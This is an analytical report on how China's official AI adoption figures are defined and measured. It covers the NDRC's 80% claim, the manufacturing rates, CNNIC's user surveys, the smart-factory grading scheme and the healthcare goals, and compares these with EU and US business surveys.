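In the second half of 2026, Chinese officials and state media variously put AI adoption in industry at over 80%, about a third and 10.6%. They also reported more than 700 million users of generative AI. These figures can all be true because they count different things, but none measures the adoption of terminals and agents, for which the State Council set its 90% target. The figure of over 80%, the closest to 90%, has the least published explanation.

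### The national figures side by side

Most of the numbers appear in two Chinese state media articles from early December 2026. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported the NDRC's figure for "key industries" on 1 December. Two days later, Economic Daily reported the manufacturing rates and the number of generative AI users. The most recent user count with a published method is in CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), the February edition of the internet centre's twice-yearly report.

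| Figure | Period | Who gave it | Population | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | Not stated; in print by November 2026 | NDRC | "Key industries", with no list | Not published |
| Over 30% | End of 2025, repeated up to the third quarter of 2026 | MIIT | Above-scale manufacturers | Not published |
| 34.2% | First half of 2026 | Economic Daily, with no source | Key scenarios in above-scale manufacturing | Not published |
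| Over one third | Third quarter of 2026 | NBS | Key scenarios in above-scale manufacturing | Not published |
| 10.6% | Third quarter of 2026 | A researcher quoted in Economic Daily | "Firms", apparently above-scale manufacturers | Using large models to change their business |
| Over 700 million | First half of 2026 | Economic Daily, with no source | People | Not stated |
| 602 million, or 42.8% | December 2025 | CNNIC | Everyone in China | Any use of generative AI in the past six months |

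Several of these figures are minimums, which makes it hard to see a trend. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, told reporters that more than 30% of large industrial firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK. MIIT officials repeated "over 30%" in August, and Economic Daily gave the same figure for the end of September. The true rate could have risen from 31% to 39% in that time or not changed at all.

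The figures also describe slightly different groups of companies. RTHK refers to "industrial enterprises", a category that in Chinese statistics includes mines and power plants, while the August figure covers only manufacturers. The difference may only reflect a loose translation.

### Where does "over 80 percent" come from?

The figure appeared on 18 November 2026 in Economic Information Daily, a business newspaper owned by Xinhua. The newspaper attributed it to "NDRC data" without specifying the industries, date or method. Xinhua's English report two weeks later has the same examples and quotes many of the same people, so the two articles amount to one source. The NDRC doesn't appear to have published any document that explains the figure.

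Both articles print the 80% figure close to remarks made at a press conference on 3 November by Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. Wang may not have announced the figure there. Farmers' Daily and the financial news service Yicai both reported Wang's other remarks on AI at some length, but neither included the 80% figure in its account of the conference. The NDRC may have released the number separately, or the two outlets may have left it out.

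Wang said that the NDRC would draw up a guide for classifying the situations in which organisations use AI. So in November 2026 the planners were still working on a common list of uses, which makes it less likely that they had reached 80% by checking each industry against one.

The 80% figure is very unlikely to be the share of firms in key industries that use AI. Manufacturing must be one of those industries, since smart factories are the newspaper's leading example, and only a little over 30% of above-scale manufacturers use AI. If manufacturers were half of the firms counted, the overall rate would be at most about 65%, even if every other firm used AI. The rate could reach 80% only if manufacturers were no more than about 29% of the firms.

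Other readings fit better. The NDRC might have counted only the leading firms in each industry, or counted the industries in which at least some firms use AI. In the previous section's invented economy, the second method gave an adoption rate of 90%, although only 27% of firms used AI. The Chinese phrase, *zhengti shentoulü* ("overall penetration rate"), suggests that the figure combines several industries' rates, which requires weighting them. A rate weighted by output would be much higher than the share of firms using AI, because large firms are more likely to use it.

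The 80% figure could also come from a commercial survey. CNNIC cites an August 2025 page on the NDRC's website for a finding by the market research company IDC that the share of Chinese industrial firms using large models or agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. The NDRC has therefore circulated a company's survey results before, but nothing confirms that it did so with the 80% figure.

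Xinhua's own report gives a reason to doubt that the figure reflects deep use of AI. It quotes Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, as saying that many applications had until recently remained "in sample-project phases". Zhu expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, and wants schools, hospitals and government offices to go more slowly. His comments are consistent with most priority industries using some AI somewhere, but hard to reconcile with AI already doing 80% of any kind of work.

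### About a third of larger manufacturers

The manufacturing rates are better because they at least cover a known population, above-scale firms. Accounts of MIIT's August briefing still differ slightly on what those firms had done. CCTV, the state broadcaster, described an adoption rate for AI technology, while Xinhua wrote that AI "covered" more than 30% of the firms. Neither described a survey or a threshold for adoption, so a factory with one AI camera for spotting defects may well count.

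The key-scenario adoption rate is supposed to go further and capture AI use in selected manufacturing activities. Mao Shengyong, a deputy head of the NBS, said on 19 October 2026 that it was over one third, according to a report on the financial website 东方财富网, *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过了1/3* (2026). The rate was already above that level in the first half of the year, at 34.2%, so Mao's figure doesn't show any growth over the summer.

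The 34.2% rate is oddly close to the share of firms that use AI at all, which MIIT puts at "over 30%". Suppose officials listed ten key scenarios, such as design and quality control, and calculated the rate across every combination of firm and scenario. Each firm without AI would then count as ten cases of non-use. If 35% of firms used AI, they would have to use it in an average of 98% of the scenarios to produce a rate of 34.2%, which is implausible. If 50% of firms used AI, they would have to use it in 68% of the scenarios, but it would then be strange for MIIT to report the share of firms as only "over 30%".

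A simpler explanation is that a firm is counted if it uses AI in at least one key scenario. The two rates would then measure nearly the same thing, which would explain why they are so close. Officials might also give large firms more weight, or use a different sample for each rate. Until they publish the formula, 34.2% cannot be taken as the share of manufacturing work that involves AI.

The August briefing also included a much higher figure for the top tier of smart factories, where AI is used in more than 70% of business scenarios. This figure covers only a handful of showcase plants, so it isn't comparable to the 70% target for 2027.

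The 10.6% is lower than the others mainly because it counts only the use of large models, the systems behind chatbots and agents. Much factory AI consists of smaller programs that inspect parts or predict breakdowns. Economic Daily took the figure from Li Shupin, a researcher at an institute under MIIT. If it covers the same firms as the 30%, about a third of the manufacturers that use AI use large models to change how they do business. The 10.6% is probably the most informative manufacturing figure for the State Council's target, because agents usually run on large models.

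IDC's 47.5% is inconsistent with these rates, because the share of firms using large models or agents in 2025 can't exceed the share using any AI, which was only a little over 30%. IDC may have surveyed bigger or more digital firms, or counted trials. CNNIC publishes the result without describing the sample or giving the survey question. Quoting it beside the official rates mixes two populations.

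### What the statistics bureau asks firms

The NBS asks firms about AI in a survey, but the answers are not public. The question is on Form 109, an annual return on information technology and digital transformation, which Beijing's statistics bureau reprinted in January 2026 as part of the rules for monitoring the digital economy. Firms had to file the form for 2025 online by 16 March 2026, and provincial offices had until 15 April to check the data and pass them on.

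In question 14, firms tick the AI technologies they use from a list: text analysis and mining, speech recognition, generation of text or speech, image recognition, process optimisation or decision support with AI robots, machine learning and data mining, driverless technology such as drones, "other", and "none". In question 15, they report what they use AI for, such as marketing, production, logistics or hiring. In question 16, they report how they got the software, for example by buying it ready-made or having their own staff write it.

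The form has no minimum for how often or how widely a firm must use AI, and its examples are broad. Machine translation counts as AI in office administration, and recognising users' faces counts as AI in network security. A trading company that translates its emails by machine and a carmaker whose production lines depend on AI could therefore both honestly tick a box. Question 15 would help to tell them apart if the NBS published the results by function.

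Firms have a legal duty to answer. The Statistics Law, which the form quotes, allows fines of up to 100,000 yuan for refusing or for giving false data, and up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. This duty should produce a far higher response rate than a voluntary survey, but answers can still be wrong if a bookkeeper has to guess whether the firm's accounting software contains machine learning.

Beijing's rules restrict the data to the statistical system and related departments and say it will not be released "for now". So the best-designed measure of business adoption in China can inform officials, but people outside government can't use it to settle arguments. It is also unlikely to be the direct source of the key-scenario rate, because the form is annual and officials have given the rate for the first half of the year and again in the third quarter. The rate may instead come from data that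 MIIT itself collects from firms.

On a companion return, Form 110, certain firms linked to the digital economy report how much they earn with digital technology. The results are closer to a measure of e-commerce than of AI. Retailers report sales in which cloud computing, connected devices or AI played a "moderate" part, and a sale through an app counts. Shops, hotels and restaurants may estimate the amount from the share of their staff or wages that goes to IT work, but if their online sales are higher than the estimate, they report those instead.

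### How CNNIC counts users of generative AI

CNNIC's user count has the clearest method of the official figures. It comes from a telephone survey of residents aged six and over, which reached 30,000 people in an earlier edition. A computer generates the phone numbers by adding random digits to real exchange codes, with mobile phones and home landlines handled separately, and each province has its own sample. CNNIC weights the answers to match official population data. For rates such as the share of people online, it gives a margin of error of 0.64 percentage points.

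That margin covers only random sampling error, not errors from people who hang up or who use AI in a search engine without knowing it. The threshold for counting as a user matters more, because it includes anyone who has used a generative AI product in the past six months, even someone who tried a chatbot once in July and never used it again.

By this definition, adoption rose from 17.7% of the population in December 2024 to 36.5% in June 2025 and 42.8% in December 2025. Economic Daily's figure of over 700 million for the first half of 2026 would be about half the population. The newspaper doesn't name its source, but CNNIC is the most likely one because the figure fits the trend in its earlier data.

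CNNIC calculates these percentages from China's whole population, including infants and the 279 million people who don't go online. TechNode's *China's generative AI user base hits 515 million, doubling in H1 2025* (2025) incorrectly described the 36.5% as a share of internet users. As a share of the 1.125 billion internet users, the 602 million users in December 2025 come to about 54%, and 700 million would be about 62%. Both bases are legitimate, but comparing a 2025 rate based on the whole population with a 2026 rate based on internet users would overstate growth.

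The number is also a poor measure of AI use at work. Students make up 30.1% of users, and retired or unemployed people another 14%. Factory workers make up 1.3%, and people in farming, forestry and fishing 2.3%. The most common use by far is answering questions (76%), while 32.5% of users produce summaries, minutes or slides and 10.8% work with computer code. In the same survey, 13.9% of internet users with a job said their work was "related to AI", a term CNNIC does not define.

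A rise to 700 million users is therefore compatible with slow adoption in factories. Most of a firm's staff could use chatbots on their own phones while the firm truthfully tells a ministry that it uses no AI.

### Which figure is closest to the 90% rate?

None of the headline figures covers the terminals and agents in the State Council's target. The 80% figure concerns industries, and although readers will probably connect it with the 90% target, the NDRC has not presented it as progress toward that target.

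CNNIC's user rate is the nearest in form if the target refers to people, although it covers generative AI and not terminals or agents as such. Further down, the same report has some numbers about terminals:

| CNNIC figure, December 2025 | Share of the group that CNNIC used | Rough share of the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI through an assistant built into a mobile device | 41.4% of generative AI users | 18% |
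| People who go online with a wearable device | 26.9% of internet users | 22% |
| People who go online with smart home devices | 20.8% of internet users | 17% |
| People who go online with an intelligent robot | 4.4% of internet users | 4% |
| People who go online with a phone | 99.6% of internet users | 80% |

The right-hand column is converted from CNNIC's numbers. The groups overlap, so adding them would count many people twice, and an internet-connected wearable may not contain any AI. Still, these figures are the closest thing to a published baseline for the State Council's list of devices.

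The row for phones shows how much the adoption rate depends on the definition. If any phone with a basic voice assistant counted as an intelligent terminal and officials divided by internet users, China would already be far above 90%. The rate would be about 18% if only people who use the built-in assistant counted and officials divided by the whole population. Even those people use it little. According to usage data in CNNIC's report, users of phone makers' AI assistants spend 5.7 minutes a month on them, compared with 143.2 minutes for the separate apps of internet and AI companies.

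Only 80.1% of China's population used the internet in the second half of 2025. If the 90% target covered everyone in China, more people would have to use AI devices or agents than now use the internet. That is a good reason to doubt that officials would measure adoption against the whole population.

The official figures don't measure the use of agents. CNNIC doesn't separate people who use an agent from those who chat with a bot, and the 10.6% figure for large models includes firms whether or not they have an agent. Economic Daily reports shipments of more than 100 million intelligent terminals in the first half of 2026, but shipments don't measure use.

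The 5G plan's use of *pujilü* only for people is a weaker clue than it first seemed, because officials now use the word for the share of people with generative AI, the share of manufacturers with AI and the rate of use in key scenarios. It can evidently apply to any population. In the manufacturing rates, *yingyong pujilü* clearly means how widely firms *use* a technology. The State Council's sentence ends with the same two words, which makes it a bit more likely that owning an unused device would not count as adoption.

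### Who is missing from the figures?

Small firms are the largest group missing from the official figures. CNNIC counts 64.69 million small and medium-sized firms in operation, of which 73.6% are micro firms, the smallest official category. Manufacturers make up 9.3% of the total, or about six million. The rates that MIIT and the NBS publish cover only above-scale industrial firms, of which China has roughly half a million, so they leave out more than nine in ten manufacturers.

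If 30% of the half a million firms counted use AI, that is 150,000 firms, or 2.5% of all six million manufacturers. The true share must be higher, since some small workshops surely use a chatbot or an AI design tool. But it could be 5% or 25%, and no official figure shows which is closer. Leaving out small firms matters much less when adoption is measured by output.

None of the published business adoption rates cover farms. Form 109 goes only to above-scale industrial and service firms, licensed construction firms, property developers, and larger shops, hotels and restaurants, so it doesn't cover farms either. The NDRC often mentions AI that identifies crop pests, but it gives examples rather than the share of farms that use it.

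There is a public national AI adoption rate for manufacturing but not for services, although the NBS collects data from the larger service firms. The national form does not cover banks and insurers. Beijing's statistics bureau first added them in the 2025 round, using a separate form with the same AI questions.

These gaps bias the figures in different directions. Sun Xin, an engineer at a government-backed research academy for information technology, says in China Daily's *AI integration improving productivity across sectors in China* that AI spreads first in businesses that were digital from the start, such as search, social media and online shopping. Finance, healthcare and transport follow because they already hold usable data, and manufacturing and energy come later. If that is right, the published rates mostly cover a sector that adopts AI relatively late, and the rate for larger service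 firms might well be higher than a third. Including the millions of small shops and farms would probably lower the overall rate.

CNNIC could fill part of the gap fairly cheaply. In its latest survey, it asked 5,687 employees of small and medium-sized firms about business conditions, staffing and pay, and whether their firm sells online. Asking whether the firm uses AI would have given at least a rough national estimate. If CNNIC did ask, it didn't publish the answers in the chapter reporting these results.

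### Comparing China with Europe and the United States

The European Union and the United States also survey businesses about AI, with different questions and different cut-offs.

| | China, Form 109 | EU, Eurostat's survey of firms | US Census Bureau, Business Trends and Outlook Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest firms included | Mostly set by revenue; 20 million yuan a year in industry | 10 employees | Any business with employees |
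| Main exclusions | Farms, finance, small firms | Farms, finance, firms with fewer than 10 employees | Farms, businesses without employees |
| Question | Which of seven listed AI technologies the firm uses | Which of a similar list of AI technologies the firm uses | Whether the business used AI in the past two weeks |
| Frequency | Once a year | Once a year | Every two weeks |
| Results public? | No | Yes | Yes |

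The Chinese and European questions are very similar. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, also lists text mining, speech recognition, language generation, image recognition, machine learning, workflow automation and machines that move by themselves. Its follow-up questions about purpose have much the same headings as those in Form 109. If the NBS published its results broken down by number of employees, researchers could compare them reasonably fairly with Europe's.

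The American question covers a shorter period. For its first two years, it also covered fewer uses of AI. The Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot only for its job advertisements could answer no. In late 2025 the bureau widened the wording to cover any business function, so even the American results from before and after the change don't form a single series.

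Firm size strongly affects measured adoption. In Eurostat's 2024 survey, 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, but the rate was about 11% for firms with 10 to 49 employees and about 41% for those with 250 or more. The EU total rose to 20% in 2025. In mid-2025, about 9% of American businesses used AI, but that figure includes the smallest employers and is based on a narrower survey question.

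China's rate of "over 30%" isn't directly comparable with Europe's lower rate or the much lower US rate, because it covers only manufacturers above a revenue threshold that many firms with ten or twenty employees don't reach. European manufacturers of similar size would be a closer match, but even that comparison would be somewhat uncertain because MIIT hasn't published its definition of use. The available figures don't show whether larger Chinese manufacturers are ahead of, level with or behind their European counterparts.

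The NDRC's 80% can't reliably be compared with any foreign business survey, because nobody outside the NDRC knows whether it is a share of firms. CNNIC's user rate doesn't measure business adoption either. It can reasonably be compared with surveys of individuals in other countries if they also measure generative AI use over about six months as a share of the whole population. Many surveys cover only adults or only internet users, so their rates need converting first. The key-scenario rate has no obvious counterpart in the European or American surveys.

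## How would adoption in manufacturing be measured?

China publishes a national AI adoption rate for manufacturing, currently a little over 30% of above-scale firms, but the government's main AI policy for the sector sets no target for it. The policy instead sets 2027 targets for the number of models, datasets, AI agents and exemplary firms. Officials also report a fast-growing number of "smart factories", but that number doesn't measure AI use.

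### The "AI + Manufacturing" Opinions

MIIT and seven other central departments issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) to carry out the AI Plus Opinions in manufacturing. They finalised the policy on 25 December 2025 and published it on 7 January 2026. The other seven departments are the NDRC, the ministries of education and commerce, and the national agencies for the internet, state-owned companies, market regulation and data.

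| Goal for 2027 | Supply or use? |
|---|---|
| Three to five general-purpose large models in "deep application" in manufacturing | Mostly supply, since the number is of models |
| Specialised large models covering every industry | Supply |
| 1,000 high-level industrial agents | Supply |
| 100 high-quality industrial datasets | Supply |
| Two or three globally influential companies that lead an "ecosystem" | Mostly supply |
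| 500 typical application scenarios to popularise | Use |
| 1,000 benchmark enterprises | Use, if these are firms that apply AI well |

None of the goals in the table is a percentage, and the two about AI use count examples. A thousand benchmark enterprises would be about 0.2% of China's roughly half a million above-scale industrial firms, so the departments could meet every goal while most of the other firms used no AI. The policy is meant to carry out the State Council's document in manufacturing, but its goals don't include the State Council's 70% rate for 2027.

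The departments divide a manufacturer's work into five stages and suggest how a firm could judge AI in each:

- **R&D and design:** how many versions of a design engineers get through in a given time, and what share of the proposed solutions they adopt
- **Pilot testing and validation:** how efficiently the firm can simulate a product, and how much of the test list it covers
- **Production:** the share of products that pass inspection, and how often the system misses a fault or raises a false alarm
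- **Marketing and services:** how many enquiries lead to a sale, and how quickly customers get an answer
- **Operation and management:** how accurately the system predicts breakdowns, and how much the firm saves on maintenance

Firms are supposed to use these indicators to choose and adjust their models. The indicators measure how well AI works where a firm already has it, so they can't show how far it has spread. They could still help distinguish real use from a trial that nobody relies on. For example, if engineers reject nearly all of a design program's output, the firm has hardly adopted it.

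The departments also advise firms to start with business management and design, then move to testing and production in phases. A firm that follows this advice will count as an AI user in a survey of firms well before it uses AI on its production line. The share of firms using AI could therefore rise quickly with little change in how factories operate.

Officials would also have to decide whether to count software companies in a manufacturing adoption rate, since the policy covers software and IT services as well as steel, cars, textiles and electronics. Including them would almost certainly raise the rate. The departments promise "a system of application monitoring and evaluation metrics", which could settle such questions, but they give no details or date.

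### How a factory gets its grade

MIIT and five other authorities launched a four-level scheme for smart factories in October 2024, as Xinhua's *China to roll out gradient cultivation system for smart factories* (2024) reported. The levels are basic, advanced, excellent and leading. The launch document, *智能工厂梯度培育行动实施方案* (2024), doesn't mention AI in its definition of a smart factory, which is one that installs intelligent equipment and industrial software and links its machines with its information systems to improve products, production and supply chains as a whole.

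The detailed criteria are in MIIT's *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025), a notice that the same six departments issued that June. Only above-scale industrial firms can take part. They need sound finances, a clean safety record for the past three years and a minimum score on a national standard for "intelligent manufacturing maturity".

A firm first builds a basic-level factory and assesses it itself, under the general direction of the province or, for a subsidiary of a central state-owned company, the parent group. The firm has to automate its key processes, collect core data in real time and use software for management. For the advanced level, the province or the parent group checks and certifies the factory.

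An advanced factory can then apply for the "excellent" level. The province nominates candidates up to a quota, and the six departments choose among them. For the leading level, a national expert committee also reviews the application documents and visits the site. The departments put the chosen factories on a "cultivation list", and the factories then have up to two years to reach the full standard before a final inspection. A factory on the list may therefore not yet meet that standard.

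| Level | Who decides | Parts of the business covered | Minimum maturity level | Minimum share of scenarios with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The firm itself | At least production | 2 | None |
| Advanced | Province or central state-owned group | At least production, production management and business operations | 2 | None |
| Excellent | Six central departments | All five, in principle | 3 | 20% |
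| Leading | Six central departments, with an expert committee | All five | 4 | 60% |

The other two of the five parts are factory construction and R&D. The five parts don't quite match the five stages in the manufacturing policy, which makes pilot testing a separate stage and leaves out factory construction. Officials would need to do some sorting before they could use data from one scheme in the other.

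A "scenario" is an activity listed in an official reference guide. MIIT's example is people and machines working together on a production task, such as machining and inspecting engine casings. The 20% and 60% minimums come from the 2025 criteria. They may have changed, because the 2026 round has a new edition, according to the call for applications from Shanghai's industry authority (上海市经济信息化委, *关于开展2026年度卓越级智能工厂、领航级智能工厂申报工作的通知*, 2026). Shanghai also tells applicants for the leading level to expect spot checks and an oral defence.

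Provinces add their own rules at the lower levels. Chongqing's requirements for a basic factory, *2026年重庆市基础级智能工厂（数字化车间）和先进级智能工厂条件*, are quite concrete:

- At least 60% of the production equipment must be digitally controlled.
- Machines must upload 90% of the data collected from them.
- The workshop software must have at least four of six listed functions, such as scheduling or energy management.
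- The project must cut operating costs by at least 15% and raise production efficiency by at least 10%.

None of Chongqing's conditions for the basic level mentions AI. A factory could meet them all with ordinary automation and good software.

Jiangsu, an eastern industrial province, uses an online self-assessment. In *江苏省智能工厂梯度建设典型场景企业自评价参考* (2026), the province advises firms with a digitalisation score of at least 60 to test themselves against the basic level. The recommended minimum score rises by ten points per level, reaching 90 for the leading level. The system then calculates a reference grade, largely from the firm's own answers. "Basic" may therefore mean something slightly different in Jiangsu than in Chongqing.

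### Counting factories

The number of smart factories rose sharply in the second half of 2026:

| Date of report | Basic | Advanced | Excellent | Leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 35,000 | Over 8,000 | Over 500 | 15 |
| June 2026 | 35,000 | Over 8,200 | Over 500 | 15 |
| 3 November 2026 | Over 56,000 "smart factories", level not stated | Over 10,000 | Not given | Not given |
| 2 December 2026 | Over 60,000 | 13,000 | Over 750 | 49 |

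The January figures come from *智能工厂发展报告* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. MIIT's June figures are from the business news site 每经网, as is the total of 56,000, which appeared in its report on the NDRC's November press conference. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) gives the number of advanced factories in November, and the December row is from People's Daily.

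The growth was probably less sudden than it looks. The June figures are identical to those in Liu Wenxin's *智能工厂探索制造新模式*, an article on industry's results for 2025, so MIIT seems to have repeated an old count. The extra 25,000 basic factories may have taken most of a year to appear. Firms assess themselves at this level, so some of the increase could also come from more firms filling in the form.

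The newest count of graded factories doesn't give a rate of AI adoption. If each of the 60,000 factories belonged to a different firm, 12% of the half a million firms would have a graded factory, but a basic factory needn't use AI. Adding the levels together could also count some factories twice, because a factory has to qualify as basic before it can become advanced.

The count of smart factories also misses most of the firms that use AI. Even if every basic smart factory used AI and belonged to a different firm, about 90,000 of the roughly 150,000 above-scale firms that use AI would have no graded factory. So the number of smart factories is neither a minimum nor a maximum for AI use in manufacturing.

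The top two levels do require AI, but officials limit how many factories can be nominated. In the 2025 round, each of the ten provinces with the largest industrial output could nominate up to 40 factories as excellent, the next ten up to 30 and the rest up to 20. With 31 provinces, that makes at most 920 nominations, plus a few from central state-owned companies. The count could therefore leave out many factories that met the standard.

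MIIT's list of 21 performance measures for smart factories already includes an indicator that would work better, the share of scenarios in which a factory uses AI. To get a national rate, the ministry could ask a random sample of above-scale manufacturers for this figure, instead of collecting it mainly from factories that want a grade.

Officials would also need to publish the formula, because the 2025 notice doesn't explain which scenarios go into the total. Suppose a factory has digital systems in 20 scenarios and uses AI in 14 of them. Its share is 70% if officials divide by those 20, but 35% if they divide by a full list of 40.

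### The 70% claim

The claim that leading factories use AI in over 70% of their business scenarios first applied to the original 15 factories. On 2 December 2026, People's Daily gave the same figure for a second batch of 34.

This is partly a result of how officials choose the factories. A leading factory must already qualify as excellent, which requires AI in at least 20% of scenarios, and must be working toward 60%. An average above 70% shows that the chosen factories exceed the standard by a fair margin, but it is little evidence about other factories, because these were chosen partly for their use of AI.

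English-language coverage has also changed the claim. Liu wrote that AI had entered over 70% of scenarios, but CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that "industrial intelligent agents" covered that share. The difference matters because the State Council's 90% target refers to agents, not AI in general. The 34 newer factories have developed over 1,000 industrial agents, according to People's Daily, or about 30 each.

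The eight departments' manufacturing policy sets a national goal of 1,000 high-level industrial agents by 2027, but 34 factories alone now have more than 1,000 agents. The policy doesn't define "high-level", so it is hard to tell whether China has already met the goal or many of these agents don't qualify.

By MIIT's own rate, most larger manufacturers don't appear to use AI at all, but officials sometimes speak as if the leading factories were typical. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) reported that Xin Guobin, a vice minister at MIIT, told reporters in August 2026 that AI was "largely integrated across the entire industrial chain", from research to maintenance. Some Chinese firms surely use AI at each of these stages.

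### A weaving mill in the statistics

A textile mill in Taicang, near Shanghai, is a successful case of AI adoption, but the statistics would capture little of it. CGTN describes the mill's AI in more detail than most reports do, though it doesn't name the mill or give its grade.

The mill has more than 500 air-jet looms, which use compressed air to shoot each crosswise thread through the fabric. A central AI system continuously monitors yarn tension, thread speed and motor temperature. It compares these readings with a digital twin, a computer model of the production process, and adjusts 128 settings as the looms run. The mill also uses AI in sizing, the step in which workers coat the yarn so it doesn't break on the loom.

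According to CGTN, the weight of the fabric now stays within 1.2% of its target, the mill responds to orders 40% faster, and sizing uses 300 kilograms less steam per tonne of yarn. These gains are plausible and specific, but CGTN gives no earlier figure for fabric weight or total steam use, so the size of those two improvements is unclear. The numbers presumably come from the mill or the local government, which both have reasons to make the mill look good.

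With 500 looms, the mill almost certainly has annual revenue above 20 million yuan, so it would count toward MIIT's rate of "over 30%". In the statistics bureau's annual survey, it could tick machine learning as a technology and production as a purpose. It would probably also count toward the 34.2% rate for key scenarios, but not toward the 10.6% rate for large models unless its system runs on a large model.

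The mill's smart-factory grade would depend on the rest of the business. Suppose the mill has ten scenarios and uses AI in three of them: loom monitoring, process settings and steam use. At 30%, it would pass the AI test for an excellent factory but not for a leading one. If the owner never applied, it could also be a basic factory or have no grade.

The mill might not count toward the State Council's 90% rate, because looms aren't among its examples of intelligent terminals and CGTN doesn't describe the system as an agent. ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker on the list of leading factories, would be a clearer case. According to People's Daily, it has dozens of industrial agents working together so that production can switch between more than 300 product models without a noticeable break.

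Results are even harder to attribute to AI in larger plants. CGTN reports that manufacturing costs fell 58% at a GAC Aion car factory in Guangzhou, but the company combined AI with over 600 robots, new process engineering and better logistics. MIIT's averages for the whole smart-factory scheme, a 47% drop in defect rates and a 38% cut in development time, also don't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. They also lack a comparison with ungraded factories, many of which will have improved over the same period.

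### What holds factories back

Yang Chao, a researcher at the Development Research Center, the State Council's think tank, says the main obstacles to large-scale AI adoption in manufacturing are strict demands for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than the limits of large AI models. China Daily reported the remarks in November 2026. If Yang is right, better models alone won't bring adoption in factories close to 90%.

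Data is a problem because a model can't adjust a loom that sends no readings. The manufacturing policy calls such machines "dumb equipment" and advises firms to fit sensors and smart meters before trying anything ambitious. Even well-equipped factories may have few examples of the faults they want to detect, since a good production line rarely produces them. MIIT and the other departments therefore recommend fine-tuning a model already trained on other images with a small number of labelled images of defects.

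AI in factories also has to make far fewer errors than AI in offices. If an inspection system wrongly rejects 1% of good parts on a line that makes 50,000 a day, workers have 500 extra parts to check. Missed faults can be worse, because they reach customers. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails can tolerate the same error rate, which helps explain why AI may appear in a manufacturer's office first.

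Production varies so much that a system that succeeds in one factory is hard to copy in another. The Taicang mill's 128 settings suit its own looms and yarns, and a mill that weaves something else would have to collect new data and retune the system. Even a single plant may have to handle many versions of a product. The machinery maker SANY, for example, customises up to 75% of the mini excavators made at its Kunshan factory.

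Chongqing's rules give some idea of the cost. A project there must normally involve at least 5 million yuan of investment to qualify as a basic smart factory, or half that in the city's poorer districts. Five million yuan is a quarter of a year's sales for a firm that only just counts as above-scale, with revenue of 20 million yuan. The threshold covers equipment, software and networks, so AI alone may cost much less, but a small manufacturer that lacks sensors and digital machines would have to buy most of these first.

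The government is tackling problems that many firms share mainly through pilot bases, where companies can test AI applications for an industry before wide use. Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said in November that the bases would pool computing power, models and data, speed up standard-setting and make adoption easier. The bases should help most with cost and reliability, because one base can do testing that hundreds of firms would otherwise have to repeat. They will help less with differences between factories, since each factory still has to fit a tested solution to its own machines.

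Inspur Yunzhou, which runs an industrial internet platform, is building a base in Jinan, in eastern China, to improve industrial software for design, production control and business management. The problems the company hopes to solve include programs that are hard to upgrade or use, and developers' weak understanding of how factories work. Plans for the base include 20 demonstration scenarios, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026).

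Those 20 scenarios could count toward the national goal of 500, but they would affect adoption later, as manufacturers buy or update the software. Some manufacturers might become AI users without deciding to adopt AI, because their supplier had added it to a scheduling program they already had.

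## How would adoption in healthcare and education be measured?

The health authorities want AI that helps with diagnosis and treatment to reach nearly every primary-level clinic by 2030, a goal that sounds more ambitious than the State Council's 90%. The education authorities have no such goal for AI in teaching, and their firmest commitments concern lessons about AI and training for teachers. Neither the health policy nor the education plan contains a formula for calculating adoption, so a clinic or school could count as covered while hardly using AI.

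### Different products, different denominators

The AI Plus Opinions and Box 10 of the Outline promote uses of AI in healthcare and education, including health assistants, assisted diagnosis, tutoring and learning companions. The State Council also wanted AI in health insurance and in every part of teaching, so that schools could tailor lessons to each pupil on a large scale.

No single adoption rate would fit every use of AI in healthcare and education. Patients use a health assistant at home, so statisticians would divide by the number of people. A village doctor uses diagnostic software at work, so the denominator could be clinics, doctors or consultations. In a school, pupils use a learning companion but only the teacher uses a lesson-planning program, so the two would need different denominators.

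### The healthcare goals for 2027 and 2030

The National Health Commission and four other departments, including the NDRC and MIIT, issued a policy on AI in healthcare on 20 October 2025 to carry out the AI Plus Opinions. They described 24 areas of application, from reading scans to managing blood supplies. Four of their goals concern how widely institutions use AI:

| Goal | What officials would count | Out of what | Minimum use | Who reports the rate |
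|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027, institutions "widely" use AI for primary-level diagnosis, specialist decisions and patient services | Presumably institutions | Medical institutions, not further specified | Not stated | Not stated |
| By 2030, AI assistance in primary-level diagnosis and treatment has "basically" full coverage | Not stated | Presumably primary-level institutions | Not stated | Not stated |
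| By 2030, hospitals at level two and above "generally" use AI for reading images and supporting clinical decisions | Hospitals | Hospitals at level two and above | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI rehabilitation services have full coverage (no date) | Hospitals and departments | Rehabilitation hospitals, and rehabilitation departments in level-three general hospitals | Not stated | Not stated |

China grades its hospitals on three levels, with the largest and most specialised at level three. Primary-level institutions, which include community and village clinics, rank below the hospitals, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). If the clinic goal covers all of these institutions, it is the hardest of the four to meet, because a village clinic may have one doctor and very little equipment.

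The departments promise to monitor and evaluate how institutions use AI, but they don't assign the task to a particular body or commit anyone to publishing an adoption rate.

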